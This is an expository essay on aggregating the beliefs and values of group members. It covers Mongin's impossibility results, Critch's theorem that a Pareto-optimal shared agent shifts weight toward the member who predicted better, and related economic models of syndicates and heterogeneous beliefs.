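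p₀(s)v₀(s,x) = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ(s)vᵢ(s,x)

v₀(s,x) = Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ(s,x).

The second contains no probabilities because everyone supposes the same ones, which cancel. Substituting it into the first gives

Σᵢ [bᵢp₀(s) − aᵢpᵢ(s)]vᵢ(s,x) = 0.

In any state where the members' utilities are affinely independent, every bracketed term must be zero, so the ratio of member i's probability to the group's is bᵢ/aᵢ. This ratio is the same in all such states, so the group's odds between them must match those of every member with nonzero weight. Under strong Pareto every member has nonzero weight, so the members must already agree on these odds.

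How much the theorem restricts the group's beliefs depends on where the members' tastes differ. Mongin imagines two vacationers, one adventurous and one quiet. In good weather, the adventurous one cares whether they go rock climbing or canoeing, and the quiet one cares whether they have a picnic or a swim. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four activities they get. Their utilities are independent only in good weather, so the theorem restricts the group's beliefs about different kinds of good weather but not about bad weather.

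A variation on the vacationers example shows how little room there is for compromise. Suppose the adventurous one gives excellent, fair and bad weather probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the quiet one gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. In bad weather they have the same utilities, because both just want a warm hotel. The group can then satisfy strong Pareto with probabilities of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.55, a real compromise about bad weather, using weights of 0.5 and 1.5 for the actual preferences and equal weights of 1 for the hypothetical ones. But this works only because both vacationers think excellent weather is twice as likely as fair. If the quiet one thought them equally likely, no positive weights would satisfy strong Pareto.

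For two members, the compromise thus requires that in every state their tastes coincide or are opposed, or that the state belongs to a set across which they agree on the odds. This is in line with the narrow conditions in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*. Three members can compromise in other cases too. Mongin gives an example with three states where each member rules out a different state and splits their probability equally between the other two. The group assigns each state a probability of one third, which matches no member's beliefs, and gives all three members positive weight. This is possible because the members' utilities are not independent in any state.

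Similarly, if nobody's tastes vary across a set of states and the members' probabilities on it are linearly independent, the group must adopt one member's utilities there. In a large state space, one member could therefore dictate the group's beliefs about some events and another its values in others, with "a nondescript state of affairs elsewhere", as Mongin puts it. He concludes that state-dependence neither restores the original paradox nor provides an escape from it.

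A defender of the own-belief weighted sum can object that the members' actual preferences don't imply the second equation. It comes from requiring the group to respect unanimity about what the members would want if their beliefs were different. Without that requirement, any positive weights work again, and the group again has no particular belief.

### A derivation that does not assume Pareto

In 2011, the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Robert Nau accepted a group of this kind and gave it axioms of its own. They assume that each member, but not necessarily the group, satisfies the five usual axioms of subjective expected utility for the alternatives at hand. The first four axioms yield a state-dependent expected utility, and the fifth allows it to be split into a probability and a utility that does not vary with the state.

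Keeney and Nau borrow a condition on the group's preferences from the theory of choices with several objectives. A car buyer, for example, may care about price and safety, which are then attributes of the car. Keeney and Nau treat the members' expected utilities for an act as its attributes, so the flood barrier has Ann's expected utility as one attribute and Bob's as another. They then impose *utility independence*, which in general means that preferences over gambles on one attribute do not depend on the level at which the others are held. From their version of this condition, they derive that the group's expected utility for an act is a weighted average of the members' expected utilities for it.

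The result is consistent with the Pareto principle but does not assume it, so someone who distrusts unanimity under conflicting beliefs must object to a different premise. One candidate is the choice of attributes. If the group considers only the list of expected utilities for each act, it cannot tell whether Ann favors the barrier because she thinks it is likely to work or because she places a high value on its results.

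Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one does not supply the weights, which the group has to determine collectively. *Foundations for Group Decision Analysis* makes this the group's main task and extends the weighted sum to members who frame the decision differently, with different events and consequences in mind. One councillor might analyse the barrier in terms of river levels and another in terms of whether the government will pay for it. Each does a complete analysis, and the group then only has to decide how much weight to give each analysis.

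### Whether a group needs a belief of its own

The strongest argument for doing without a group belief is that councillors who analyse different events can still choose, even though they have no common list of states over which to form one. They can use W to decide whether to build the barrier. A second argument applies if each member's probabilities are only weights that summarize how that member chooses. Such weights can't be mistaken, so the group would have no grounds for replacing them with others and overruling its members on that basis.

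The opposite answer starts from the fact that people expect more from groups than choices. *Externally Bayesian Groups* proposes as an axiom of group rationality that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like a Bayesian's. Ann and Bob's group fails this test if the outsider assumes the group's tastes are stable, because its odds of a flood change with the prize.

Mongin has a "(highly qualified) preference" for keeping the group Bayesian and weakening the Pareto principle, because the "group" in his problem is a single person, the insurer, who should be as rational as the experts.

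Dietrich (2021) shows that weakening the Pareto condition lets a group both maximize expected utility and revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The only continuous and minimally Paretian rules that do both average the members' values and combine their beliefs geometrically. With two equally weighted members, the group's odds are the square root of the product of the members' odds. If Ann's odds of a flood are 4 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 1, the group's are 2 to 1. In the river example, Ann's probability of 0.8 and Bob's of 0.2 combine to 0.5, so the group chooses the coin over the river act, as it would if it averaged their probabilities.

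Whether a group's ranking of acts implies a group belief depends on the axioms behind the ranking. *Group Decisions in the Face of Differences of Opinion* identifies two sets of axioms under which it implies a consensus about the facts, equal to a weighted average of the members' probabilities. A weighted sum of expected utilities, each calculated under the member's own beliefs, implies no such consensus. It is therefore better suited to a council that is accountable to its members for its actions than to an insurer who must tell a regulator how likely a claim is. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) finds that when new evidence arrives, a Pareto optimal policy must shift weight toward the members whose beliefs predicted it best.

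## How an optimal joint policy shifts weight toward the better predictor

Building a flood barrier is a single decision, but operating one takes decades of decisions, and the river's behavior over that time is evidence about whose forecasts were right. To respect every unanimous preference, a group must therefore agree in advance on a whole *policy*, a plan that specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI, studied this problem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. In his setup, two members with different values and different models of the world choose a policy for a machine that will act on their behalf.

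Critch had in mind a couple who buy a domestic robot, and two countries that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build one each. Differences in belief matter in the second case because AI developers disagree widely about how hard it is to align such a system with anyone's values, as Critch's research institute, MIRI, points out in *New paper*, its announcement of the result. The mathematics does not require the shared agent to be a machine, and Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that it could be a corporation.

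### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch's example, Ann and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what the other gets. They disagree about whether the cake will look red-tinted or green-tinted to the robot's camera. Ann gives red a probability of 0.9, while Bob gives it 0.1. Neither cares about the tint.

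Suppose they program the robot to give the whole cake to Ann if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Ann and Bob each see a 0.9 chance of winning, so each values the bet at 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. An even split is worth only 20 to each of them, so both prefer the bet. They prefer it because each expects to win. Both would turn down a fair coin toss for the cake, which is worth 15, and take half instead. If half a cake were worth more than 27 to them, they would rather split it.

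A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. Let Ann's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the camera has recorded a tint, giving Ann the cake scores 30r, giving Bob the cake scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20r + 20(1 − r), which is always 20. The scores are the same for a red cake as for a green one, and the robot's choice depends only on r:

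| Ann's weight r | What the robot does | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake or splits it | At most 20 | At least 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Ann the cake or splits it | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Ann the cake | 30 | 0 |

In every row, at least one member expects less than the 27 that the bet offers. The robot could also use the cake's tint to break either of the two ties. For example, at r = 1/3 it could split a red cake and give Bob a green one. Bob values that policy at 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, but Ann values it at only 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is still less than 27. The robot could carry out the bet itself only if giving the cake to Ann and giving it to Bob both had the top score at the same r. Those two options tie only at r = 1/2,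 where each scores 15 and splitting scores 20.

Fixed weights do favour the bet if we apply them before the robot looks. With a weight of 1 for each member, the own-belief weighted sum is 27 + 27 = 54 for the bet and 40 for the split. To see how the two calculations come apart, write the sum with one bracket for each tint:

W = [0.9 × Ann's utility if red + 0.1 × Bob's utility if red] + [0.1 × Ann's utility if green + 0.9 × Bob's utility if green].

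The robot can maximize each bracket separately. If the cake looks red, only the first bracket matters, and in it Ann's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's. Giving Ann the cake adds 27 to the sum, splitting it adds 20, and giving it to Bob adds 3. So when the cake looks red, a robot that maximizes W must act as if Ann's weight were 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Maximizing W multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what the camera recorded.

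### The theorem and the hidden coin

Critch proves the same result for problems with any number of steps. Each member has a model that consists of hidden states, probabilities for how the machine's actions change the state, and probabilities for what the machine observes in each state. Computer scientists call such a model, together with a utility function, a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The utility function here covers whole sequences of states, so a member can care about the intermediate states as well as the final one. Ann's and Bob's models must have the same possible actions, the same possible observations and the same number of steps. They can differ in everything else, including which hidden states they contain.

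The proof starts with the same picture as the geometric proof of Harsanyi's theorem, with policies in place of lotteries. Each policy π is a point given by Ann's expected utility E₁(π) and Bob's expected utility E₂(π), but each is now calculated with that member's own model. The attainable points again form a convex region, because Critch assumes that the machine can draw a random number at the outset, remember it, and use it to choose which of several policies to follow from then on. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both members. Its point then lies on the upper right edge of the region, and a straight line can touch the region there without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives two weights, a₁ and a₂, neither of them negative, for which the policy maximizes

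a₁E₁(π) + a₂E₂(π).

Conversely, any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto optimal. (Critch and Russell use a stricter definition, which also rules out a policy if another is better for one member and no worse for the other. The converse then requires both weights to be positive. With a weight of zero for Bob, the machine might waste something that he would have liked and Ann had no use for.)

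This is the own-belief weighted sum again, with policies in place of acts. It does not yet show what the machine should do halfway through its task, so Critch introduces a fictitious model in which somebody tosses a biased coin before the machine starts, and the machine never sees the coin. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, serve as the coin's probabilities, so it lands on Ann's side with probability a₁ and on Bob's with probability a₂. The world then works as that person believes, and only that person's utility function counts.

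A policy's expected utility in this model is a₁E₁(π) + a₂E₂(π), the same sum that Pareto-optimal policies maximize. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal for Ann and Bob if and only if it is the best policy for a single agent who faces the hidden coin, for some bias of the coin. After any history of observations and actions, such an agent should update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and choose the action with the highest expected utility from there on.

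What the machine has observed is evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it landed on Ann's side is now proportional to a₁ times the probability that Ann's model gave to those observations. The machine's next action must therefore maximize

a₁ · p₁(observations | past actions) · E₁[U₁ | history, next action]
+ a₂ · p₂(observations | past actions) · E₂[U₂ | history, next action].

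Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that Ann and Bob gave to everything the machine has observed so far, taking its past actions as fixed. The two expectations assume that the machine will follow the rule at every later step. One therefore solves the problem backwards, starting with the best action after each complete history and then moving to the step before, which is why Critch calls the rule a recursion. If both members gave an observed history zero probability, the expression is zero, so the theorem allows any action.

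The machine uses Ann's beliefs to judge what is good for Ann and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob, and it changes their relative weight according to how well each predicted what it has observed. Suppose Ann gives a flood a probability of 0.8 every winter and Bob gives it 0.2, and neither revises these probabilities. Each flood multiplies Ann's weight relative to Bob's by 4, and each dry winter divides it by 4, so a flood followed by a dry winter returns the relative weight to its starting value. The starting weights a₁ and a₂ never change, but the machine behaves as if they had because it no longer has to provide for histories that did not happen.

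With the hidden coin, the machine maximizes expected utility using one probability function and one utility function, but the utility function depends on the coin. Giving Ann the cake is worth 30 if the coin landed on her side and 0 if it landed on Bob's. The impossibility theorems exclude utilities that vary with the state in this way, and neither member believes in the coin, so it does not get around the theorems.

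Harsanyi's rule is the special case in which the members have the same beliefs. They then always give the same probability to the machine's observations, so this common factor drops out and the machine maximizes the expected value of a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ with the original weights throughout. The weights also stay fixed if the members disagree only about matters on which the machine's observations have no bearing, but the machine then has to calculate each member's expected utility with that member's own beliefs.

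### How the starting weights matter

The theorem does not specify the starting weights, which make a large difference in the cake example. The robot gives the whole cake to Ann if her weight after the observation is more than twice Bob's, gives it to Bob if his is more than twice hers, and otherwise splits it.

| Starting weights, Ann to Bob | After a red tint | After a green tint | Ann expects | Bob expects |
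|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 9 to 1, Ann gets the cake | 1 to 9, Bob gets the cake | 27 | 27 |
| 6 to 1 | 54 to 1, Ann gets the cake | 6 to 9, they split it | 29 | 18 |
| 20 to 1 | 180 to 1, Ann gets the cake | 20 to 9, Ann gets the cake | 30 | 0 |

Any starting ratio of weights between 2 to 9 and 9 to 2 produces the even bet. A member can therefore lose a good deal of weight without changing what the machine does, but a small further loss can then give the whole cake to someone else.

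The last row shows that Pareto optimality alone is a weak requirement. Critch observes that ignoring one member entirely is also Pareto optimal, and that nobody would expect two countries to agree to it. Each party to a negotiation has a best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) and will reject any policy worse than this alternative. If Bob could get 19 by walking away, he would reject starting weights of 6 to 1.

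The weights do not always determine how much each member can expect. At exactly 9 to 2, the robot is indifferent after a green tint between giving Bob the cake and splitting it. The policies worth (27, 27) and (29, 18), and every mixture of the two, are equally good by the robot's rule, although Bob would reject some of them. Critch lists this as an open problem and suggests adjusting the members' utilities very slightly to make the edge of the region curved, so that each pair of weights picks out a single point.

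In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch gave a practical reason for members to insist on Pareto optimality. Negotiators do not know exactly how good the other side's alternatives are, so if they leave a possible improvement for one side unused, they needlessly risk that side finding the plan worse than its alternative and leaving. Critch said the theorem was descriptive, not a recommendation, and partly a negative result, because a policy that everyone finds attractive at the start can treat the people with mistaken beliefs badly. Whether bets of this kind should count as improvements is a separate dispute.

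### Settling bets, or learning what is right

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* offers two interpretations of the shifting weights. According to one, the machine in effect settles a bet between the members at every step. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Both will gladly agree to give Ann more influence over the machine if the Horsemen appear and less if they don't. By the theorem, their appearance multiplies her weight relative to his by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a quiet day divides it by 8. If the members could still make a bet that both of them liked and the machine could settle, its policy would not be Pareto optimal.

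This reading also explains why the machine responds to facts that neither member cares about. Critch and Russell compare it to a person who holds the stakes when two friends bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither friend would base any important decision on the answer, but the person holding the money needs it to decide whom to pay.

In the other interpretation, the hidden coin really does determine both how the world works and which utility function is correct, so the machine's observations are evidence about what it ought to pursue. Critch admits that many would call this mixing of "is" and "ought" a type error, but connects it to the common feeling that we can answer moral questions by observing the world. If someone's mind were in effect a Pareto-optimal compromise between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, a shift of weight between them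 might feel to that person like discovering a moral truth.

This does not work well as an account of moral learning, because a cake's tint has nothing to do with who should eat it. In the fictitious model, a red tint supports Ann's claim only because the coin ties her forecasts to her utilities. If she and Bob swapped forecasts but kept their utilities, the same tint would support Bob's claim. Neither of them thinks the tint bears on anyone's claim to the cake, and both may keep their beliefs and values entirely separate in their own thinking.

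The shift in values disappears if the group also includes Carol and Dan, who made simple averaging work in the banana example. Carol has Ann's utilities and Bob's forecasts, Dan has Bob's utilities and Ann's forecasts, and all four members start with equal weight. A red tint multiplies Ann's and Dan's weights by 0.9 and Bob's and Carol's by 0.1. Ann's utility function now has a total weight of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 from Ann and Carol, and Bob's has 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 from Bob and Dan. The robot has become more confident in the forecasters who predicted red, but it still weights the two utility functions equally, so it splits the cake. Observations therefore shift a group's values only to the extent that its members' beliefs and values are correlated, and the "moral evidence" in the original example comes entirely from the absence of Carol and Dan.

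### What the members must know about each other

Critch assumes that the members have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The algebra works for any two models without this assumption, which is meant to ensure that the members would still hold their models after hearing each other out. If Ann found out that Bob had watched the baker ice the cake, she would treat his 0.9 for green as evidence, revise her forecast, and no longer want the bet. She might also concede some weight to Bob in exchange for what he knows. Critch lists this kind of trade as an open problem, along with the incentive to report beliefs dishonestly.

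A theorem by Robert Aumann makes the assumption look demanding. If two people start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Ann and Bob can therefore keep disagreeing openly only if their priors differ. Filan raised this in the interview and asked whether persistent disagreement between two people was irrational. Critch replied that a common prior is extremely unrealistic for people with different genes and cultures.

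Critch later doubted that people ever have full common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people might argue about whether a loss of privacy would cause distress without noticing that they mean different things by "distress". That doubt weakens the objection from Aumann's theorem, but it applies equally to Critch's own assumption. In a footnote, the two 2017 papers assume somewhat less, requiring only that the members have reached a "persistent disagreement" which the machine cannot mediate. Critch also told Filan that the framework is bad at handling how people ordinarily revise their beliefs just by thinking, without observing anything new, which an ideal Bayesian never does.

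### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule. They used FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid, and added a second goal. One member wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not aim for. The agent always knows which square it is on. Desai and colleagues computed its policy in advance, using an approximate method that covered 331 possible values of the members' relative weight, and then ran it in two worlds.

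In the world where every move succeeds, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned and went to goal 1. The member who expected no slips had given each success a probability of 1 and the other member had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the first member's relative weight by 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by about 6. In the slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The member who expected no slips had given that event a probability of zero, so this member's weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

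The researchers also tracked how much reward the losing member expected as the agent moved. From each position the agent passed through, they ran 100 simulations in the world that member believed in and averaged the member's reward. In the slippery world, the loser's expected reward collapsed at the first slip. In the other world, the member who believed the ice was slippery expected a high reward until the ninth frame, when the figure dropped sharply. Until then, this member thought a slip was likely to come soon, and a single slip would have shifted all the weight to them. Even on slippery ice, eight successes in a row have a probability of about 0.17, so this member had no strong reason to admit to having been wrong.

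These results confirm little more than that the program does what the theorem requires. Desai and colleagues tested only one kind of agent and did not compare it with one that kept its weights fixed. In the reports published by NIPS 2018, one reviewer also wanted more experiments, including some in which the agent could not observe everything. Another pointed out that, despite the paper's title, the agent does no reinforcement learning, because it has both models from the start and only has to plan. A third called the paper "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would accept a Pareto-optimal policy over a fairer one, or that they could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

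### Related models from 2025 and 2026

Critch told Filan that by the end of 2020 individual researchers had taken an interest in the result, but it had not led to a flurry of further work. More recent papers study similarly structured problems, in which one policy has to work for several models or several sets of preferences.

Weights can also shift when members agree about the facts but differ in patience. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, give the example of two people who own a hotel and earn $3 million each per year. If they expand it, they pay $1 million each in that year and earn $6 million each in every later year. The patient owner values next year's dollar at two thirds of today's, and the impatient owner values it at one third. Over all years, immediate expansion is worth $11 million to the patient owner and $2 million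 to the impatient one, while never expanding is worth $9 million and $4.5 million. The two owners' combined value is highest, at about $14.1 million, if they wait exactly two years before expanding.

The delay results from the way the owners' weights change. Both owners count equally at the start. Each year multiplies the weight of the patient owner's future by two thirds and that of the impatient owner's by one third, so the patient owner's relative weight doubles every year. Valued from the moment of decision, putting off the expansion by another year always leaves the patient owner 0.67 worse off and the impatient owner 1.67 better off. Expansion is therefore worthwhile once the patient owner counts more than 2.5 times as much. The ratio is 1 at first, 2 after one year and 4 after two. An agent acting for these owners needs only a count of the years, whereas Critch's machine needs a record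 of who predicted what. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a policy based on the current state and such a count can always maximize the total, and that a computer can find it efficiently if the members' discount factors are not too close together.

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, keep the disagreement about facts but do without negotiated weights. They consider a set of models that may differ in their transition probabilities, observations and rewards, as when several experts disagree about how to model a problem, and look for the policy with the best worst-case result across the models. They show that such problems are a special case of a single model with a set of possible initial beliefs, from which an adversary picks the worst. In Critch's construction, the adversary would choose the bias of the hidden coin. For Ann and Bob's cake, this approach selects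 the even bet, since no other policy guarantees both of them 27. The chosen policy is always Pareto optimal in Critch's sense, because a policy that was better under every model would also have a better worst case. The chosen policy therefore also follows the recursion for some pair of weights. But the approach requires utilities on a common scale, because otherwise the worst result is undefined when the models belong to people with different values.

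In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), a principal pays an agent with its own interests to act. The two disagree about how actions change the state, and each evaluates the contract using its own beliefs. The payment at each step can depend on the next state. If the agent considers a transition likely and the principal considers it unlikely, a payment tied to that transition looks generous to the agent and cheap to the principal. They can therefore bet money on their disagreement without changing anyone's influence over later decisions.

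## How much influence a party can lose

The rule that shifts weight toward the better predictor has no built-in limit. After any series of observations, Ann's weight relative to Bob's is

(a₁/a₂) × p₁(observations)/p₂(observations),

the starting ratio multiplied by what statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the machine watches someone toss a coin, and Ann gives heads a probability of 0.6 on every toss while Bob gives it 0.4. Each head multiplies Ann's relative weight by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each tail divides it by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Twelve heads in twenty tosses are a surplus of four, and 1.5⁴ is about 5.

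If Ann is right, a hundred tosses will typically include about sixty heads. That is twenty more than the number of tails, and it multiplies her relative weight by about 3,300. In about three cases out of four, the coin lands heads between 55 and 65 times, which gives a multiplier between 58 and 190,000. Bob gains weight in fewer than 2% of cases.

The weight can move in one direction even if both forecasts are wrong. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* measures a forecast's error by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, which is the average amount by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds the logarithm of the forecast probability. With each toss, the logarithm of Ann's relative weight grows on average by Bob's divergence minus hers. If the real chance of heads is 0.55, Ann is less wrong than Bob, and a hundred tosses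 typically multiply her relative weight by 58. If the coin is fair, they are equally wrong. The logarithm of her relative weight then wanders without a trend, and each member keeps moving between almost no weight and almost all of it.

These figures assume that neither member learns from the tosses. Suppose both know the chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, and that Ann starts out 80% sure it is 0.6 while Bob is only 20% sure. If it is 0.6, both eventually become convinced of it and make the same predictions, so Ann's relative weight levels off at 0.8/0.2 = 4 times its starting value. Beker and Espino (2008), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, study Bayesian learners of this kind and argue for qualifying the conventional view that differing beliefs keep people trading and their portfolios fluctuating.

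Some doubt about their own model also limits how much influence a member can lose. If Ann gives Bob's model a 10% chance of being right, her probability for any series of observations is at least a tenth of his, so her weight relative to his can never fall below a tenth of its starting value.

### Why both members sign

Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5 and the machine will receive the result of one toss. Ann's weight will be 0.6 after a head and 0.4 after a tail. She thinks the probability of a head is 0.6, so she expects her weight to be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Bob expects the same for himself. Their expected weights add up to 1.04, even though their actual weights always add up to 1. Both sign because each expects to gain weight.

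Ann also has reason to think a large loss of weight unlikely. By her own probabilities, each toss multiplies Bob's weight relative to hers by an average of 0.6 × (1/1.5) + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1. Because the average never grows, very large values must be unlikely, and Ann sees at most one chance in k that Bob's relative weight will ever reach k times its starting value. For example, she sees about one chance in five that tails will at some point lead by four, which would cut her relative weight to about a fifth. Bob is certain that this will happen eventually.

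### Dividing a cake when beliefs differ

What a member loses along with the weight depends on what the group is dividing. The robot in the cake example had only three options, but suppose it can cut the cake anywhere. Ann gets a share x₁ and Bob gets x₂. If the robot maximizes the own-belief weighted sum and both of them get some cake, then in every state s

a₁p₁(s)u₁′(x₁) = a₂p₂(s)u₂′(x₂),

where u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more cake to someone who already has that much. If the left-hand side were larger, moving a crumb from Bob to Ann in that state would increase the sum. Karl Borch derived this condition in 1962 for treaties between insurers who share their risks.

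With logarithmic utility, u′(x) is 1/x, and the condition becomes x₁/x₂ = a₁p₁(s)/a₂p₂(s), so each person's share equals their updated weight. If the starting weights are equal, Ann gets 90% of a cake that looks red and Bob gets 10%. Ann and Bob each value this bet as much as a guaranteed 72% of the cake.

With linear utility, an extra crumb is worth the same however much a person already has, so the robot gives everything to the member with the larger updated weight. More risk-averse members bet less. The table gives Ann's share when both members have the same utility function and equal starting weights.

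| Utility of a share x | After a red tint | After 12 heads in 20 tosses | After 60 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| √x | 99% | 96% | Over 99.99% |
| ln x | 90% | 84% | 99.97% |
| −1/x | 75% | 69% | 98% |
| −1/x³ | 63% | 60% | 88% |

Caution slows the loser's decline but does not prevent it. Even in the last row, Bob's share shrinks towards zero as Ann's lead grows. Blume and Easley (2006) prove a general result of this kind for consumers in an economy in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* In any Pareto-optimal allocation, whether a consumer's consumption shrinks towards zero in the long run depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on attitudes to risk.

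A member can lose nearly all their weight and still keep a tolerable share if their utility function includes a minimum need. Suppose Ann and Bob each need a fifth of the cake and get utility ln(x − 0.2) from a share x. The robot sets aside a fifth for each and divides the other three fifths in proportion to the updated weights. After a red tint, Ann gets 74% and Bob 26%, and neither can fall below 20% whatever the evidence.

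### Wilson's syndicates

Often a group must also decide what to divide. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) defined a *syndicate* as a group whose members make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. He asked when such a group acts as if it had one utility function and one probability function. Such functions would be useful, for example, to a professional manager acting for the group.

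Two members with logarithmic utility and equal weights do act this way. Suppose a project pays the syndicate a total of x(s) in state s. Ann's utility is the logarithm of her fraction times x(s), which equals the logarithm of the fraction plus ln x(s). The fractions depend on the members' beliefs but not on the project. The project therefore affects the weighted sum only through

Σₛ [p₁(s) + p₂(s)] ln x(s),

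and the syndicate ranks projects like a single person who has logarithmic utility and the average of the two members' probabilities.

Suppose Ann gives a flood a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. They can buy a pump business that pays 6 in a flood and 1 in a dry winter, or a bond that pays 2 either way. At the average probability of 0.5, the expected logarithm of the payoff is 0.90 for the business and 0.69 for the bond, so they buy the business. Ann then gets 80% of the proceeds in a flood, and Bob gets 80% in a dry winter.

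This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which apply to acts that specify who gets what. The syndicate has a single belief when it compares totals, and the way it divides them settles the members' bets. If it also had to rank divisions, its odds of a flood would again depend on whose share was at stake.

If Bob's utility is 2√x and Ann's is still ln x, no single probability describes the syndicate at every total. When the total is tiny, nearly all of any increase goes to Ann, and the syndicate values extra money in a flood relative to extra money in a dry winter at close to her odds of 4 to 1. When the total is huge, nearly all of any increase goes to Bob, and the odds approach his 1 to 4.

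The difference comes from the members' *risk tolerance*, −u′/u″, which measures how readily someone takes a gamble. Tolerance equals x for the logarithm and 2x for the square root. If each member's tolerance is linear in that member's own share, with the same slope for everyone, the syndicate has a single belief whatever its members believe, and the slope determines how it combines their probabilities. A slope of 1, as with logarithms, gives a weighted average. A slope of 0, where tolerance does not depend on the share, gives the geometric rule that Dietrich reached from other premises, and members who tolerate more risk get more weight. If exactly one member is neutral towards risk, that member bears all variation in the total, and the syndicate ranks projects by that member's probabilities.

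When all the slopes are equal, each member's share in a given state is a linear function of the total. Wilson concluded that a syndicate whose members disagree can act like one person only if it shares linearly. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showed that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. Their counterexample has three members and can be adapted to the flood example. Ann and Bob, who both have logarithmic utility, together act like one person who gives a flood a probability of 0.5. Erin, who has square-root utility, also gives a flood a probability of 0.5. When choosing projects, the three therefore act as if they all held that belief, even though they do not divide the total linearly.

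Amershi and Stoeckenius point out that the order in which such a group forms then matters. Ann and Bob could recruit Erin with a prospectus listing one joint forecast and one joint utility function, but Bob and Erin have no joint forecast, so they could not recruit Ann that way.

### Walking away

After a red tint, Bob would like to reopen the agreement, but Ann has no reason to let him. The rest of the policy is still Pareto optimal at the new weights, so she would expect to lose from any change that he expects to gain from. The danger is therefore that Bob will leave. As Desai and colleagues note, people who expect little from an agent "may be tempted to end cooperation". In QuantEcon's market model, an enforcement procedure forces everyone to deliver what they promised.

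Without enforcement the members can still bet, but for smaller stakes. Suppose Ann and Bob have logarithmic utility and either can leave after seeing the tint and get 30% of a cake elsewhere. The best bet that neither will abandon gives 70% to the winner and 30% to the loser. Each values this bet as much as a guaranteed 64% of the cake, compared with 72% for the enforceable bet and 50% for an even split. Both would therefore give up something in advance to be unable to leave, although the loser will regret it.

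Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability*, study the same restriction in an economy that never ends. They consider only allocations under which no agent would ever do better by leaving for good and living on their own income. One agent has correct beliefs, and the other is always too pessimistic about how long economic expansions last. With full enforcement, the pessimist would eventually lose everything, but the right to leave keeps the pessimist's consumption above a fixed minimum.

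They also tested the model against US stock returns, which tend to continue in the same direction over short periods and reverse over longer ones. Of the versions they tried, only the one with both disagreement and limited enforcement produced both patterns with the right sign and similar size. Because they had chosen the pessimist's beliefs to match the short-term pattern, only the long-term match is evidence for the model. Cao (2018), in *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity*, likewise finds that people with incorrect beliefs always survive if they cannot pledge their future non-financial wealth, such as wages.

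### Predicting the wrong things

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on whether an observation matters to the decision. A hundred coin tosses can multiply Ann's relative weight by 3,300, while a dry winter only divides it by 4. If the machine that operates the flood barrier also records coin tosses, a member who understands coins can take control of the barrier from one who understands rivers.

A defender can reply that the members knew what the machine would observe and wanted to bet on all of it. The machine also still judges Bob's interests by his own beliefs about floods, despite Ann's success with coins. But it now gives his interests very little weight, and it judges Ann's interests by her beliefs about the river. If her beliefs are wrong, the barrier may serve neither of them well. Observing the river will eventually correct the weights, but slowly. Once the tosses stop, the weights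 return to where they began only after there have been about six more dry winters than flood winters. If Bob is right that only one winter in five brings a flood, that will take about ten years.

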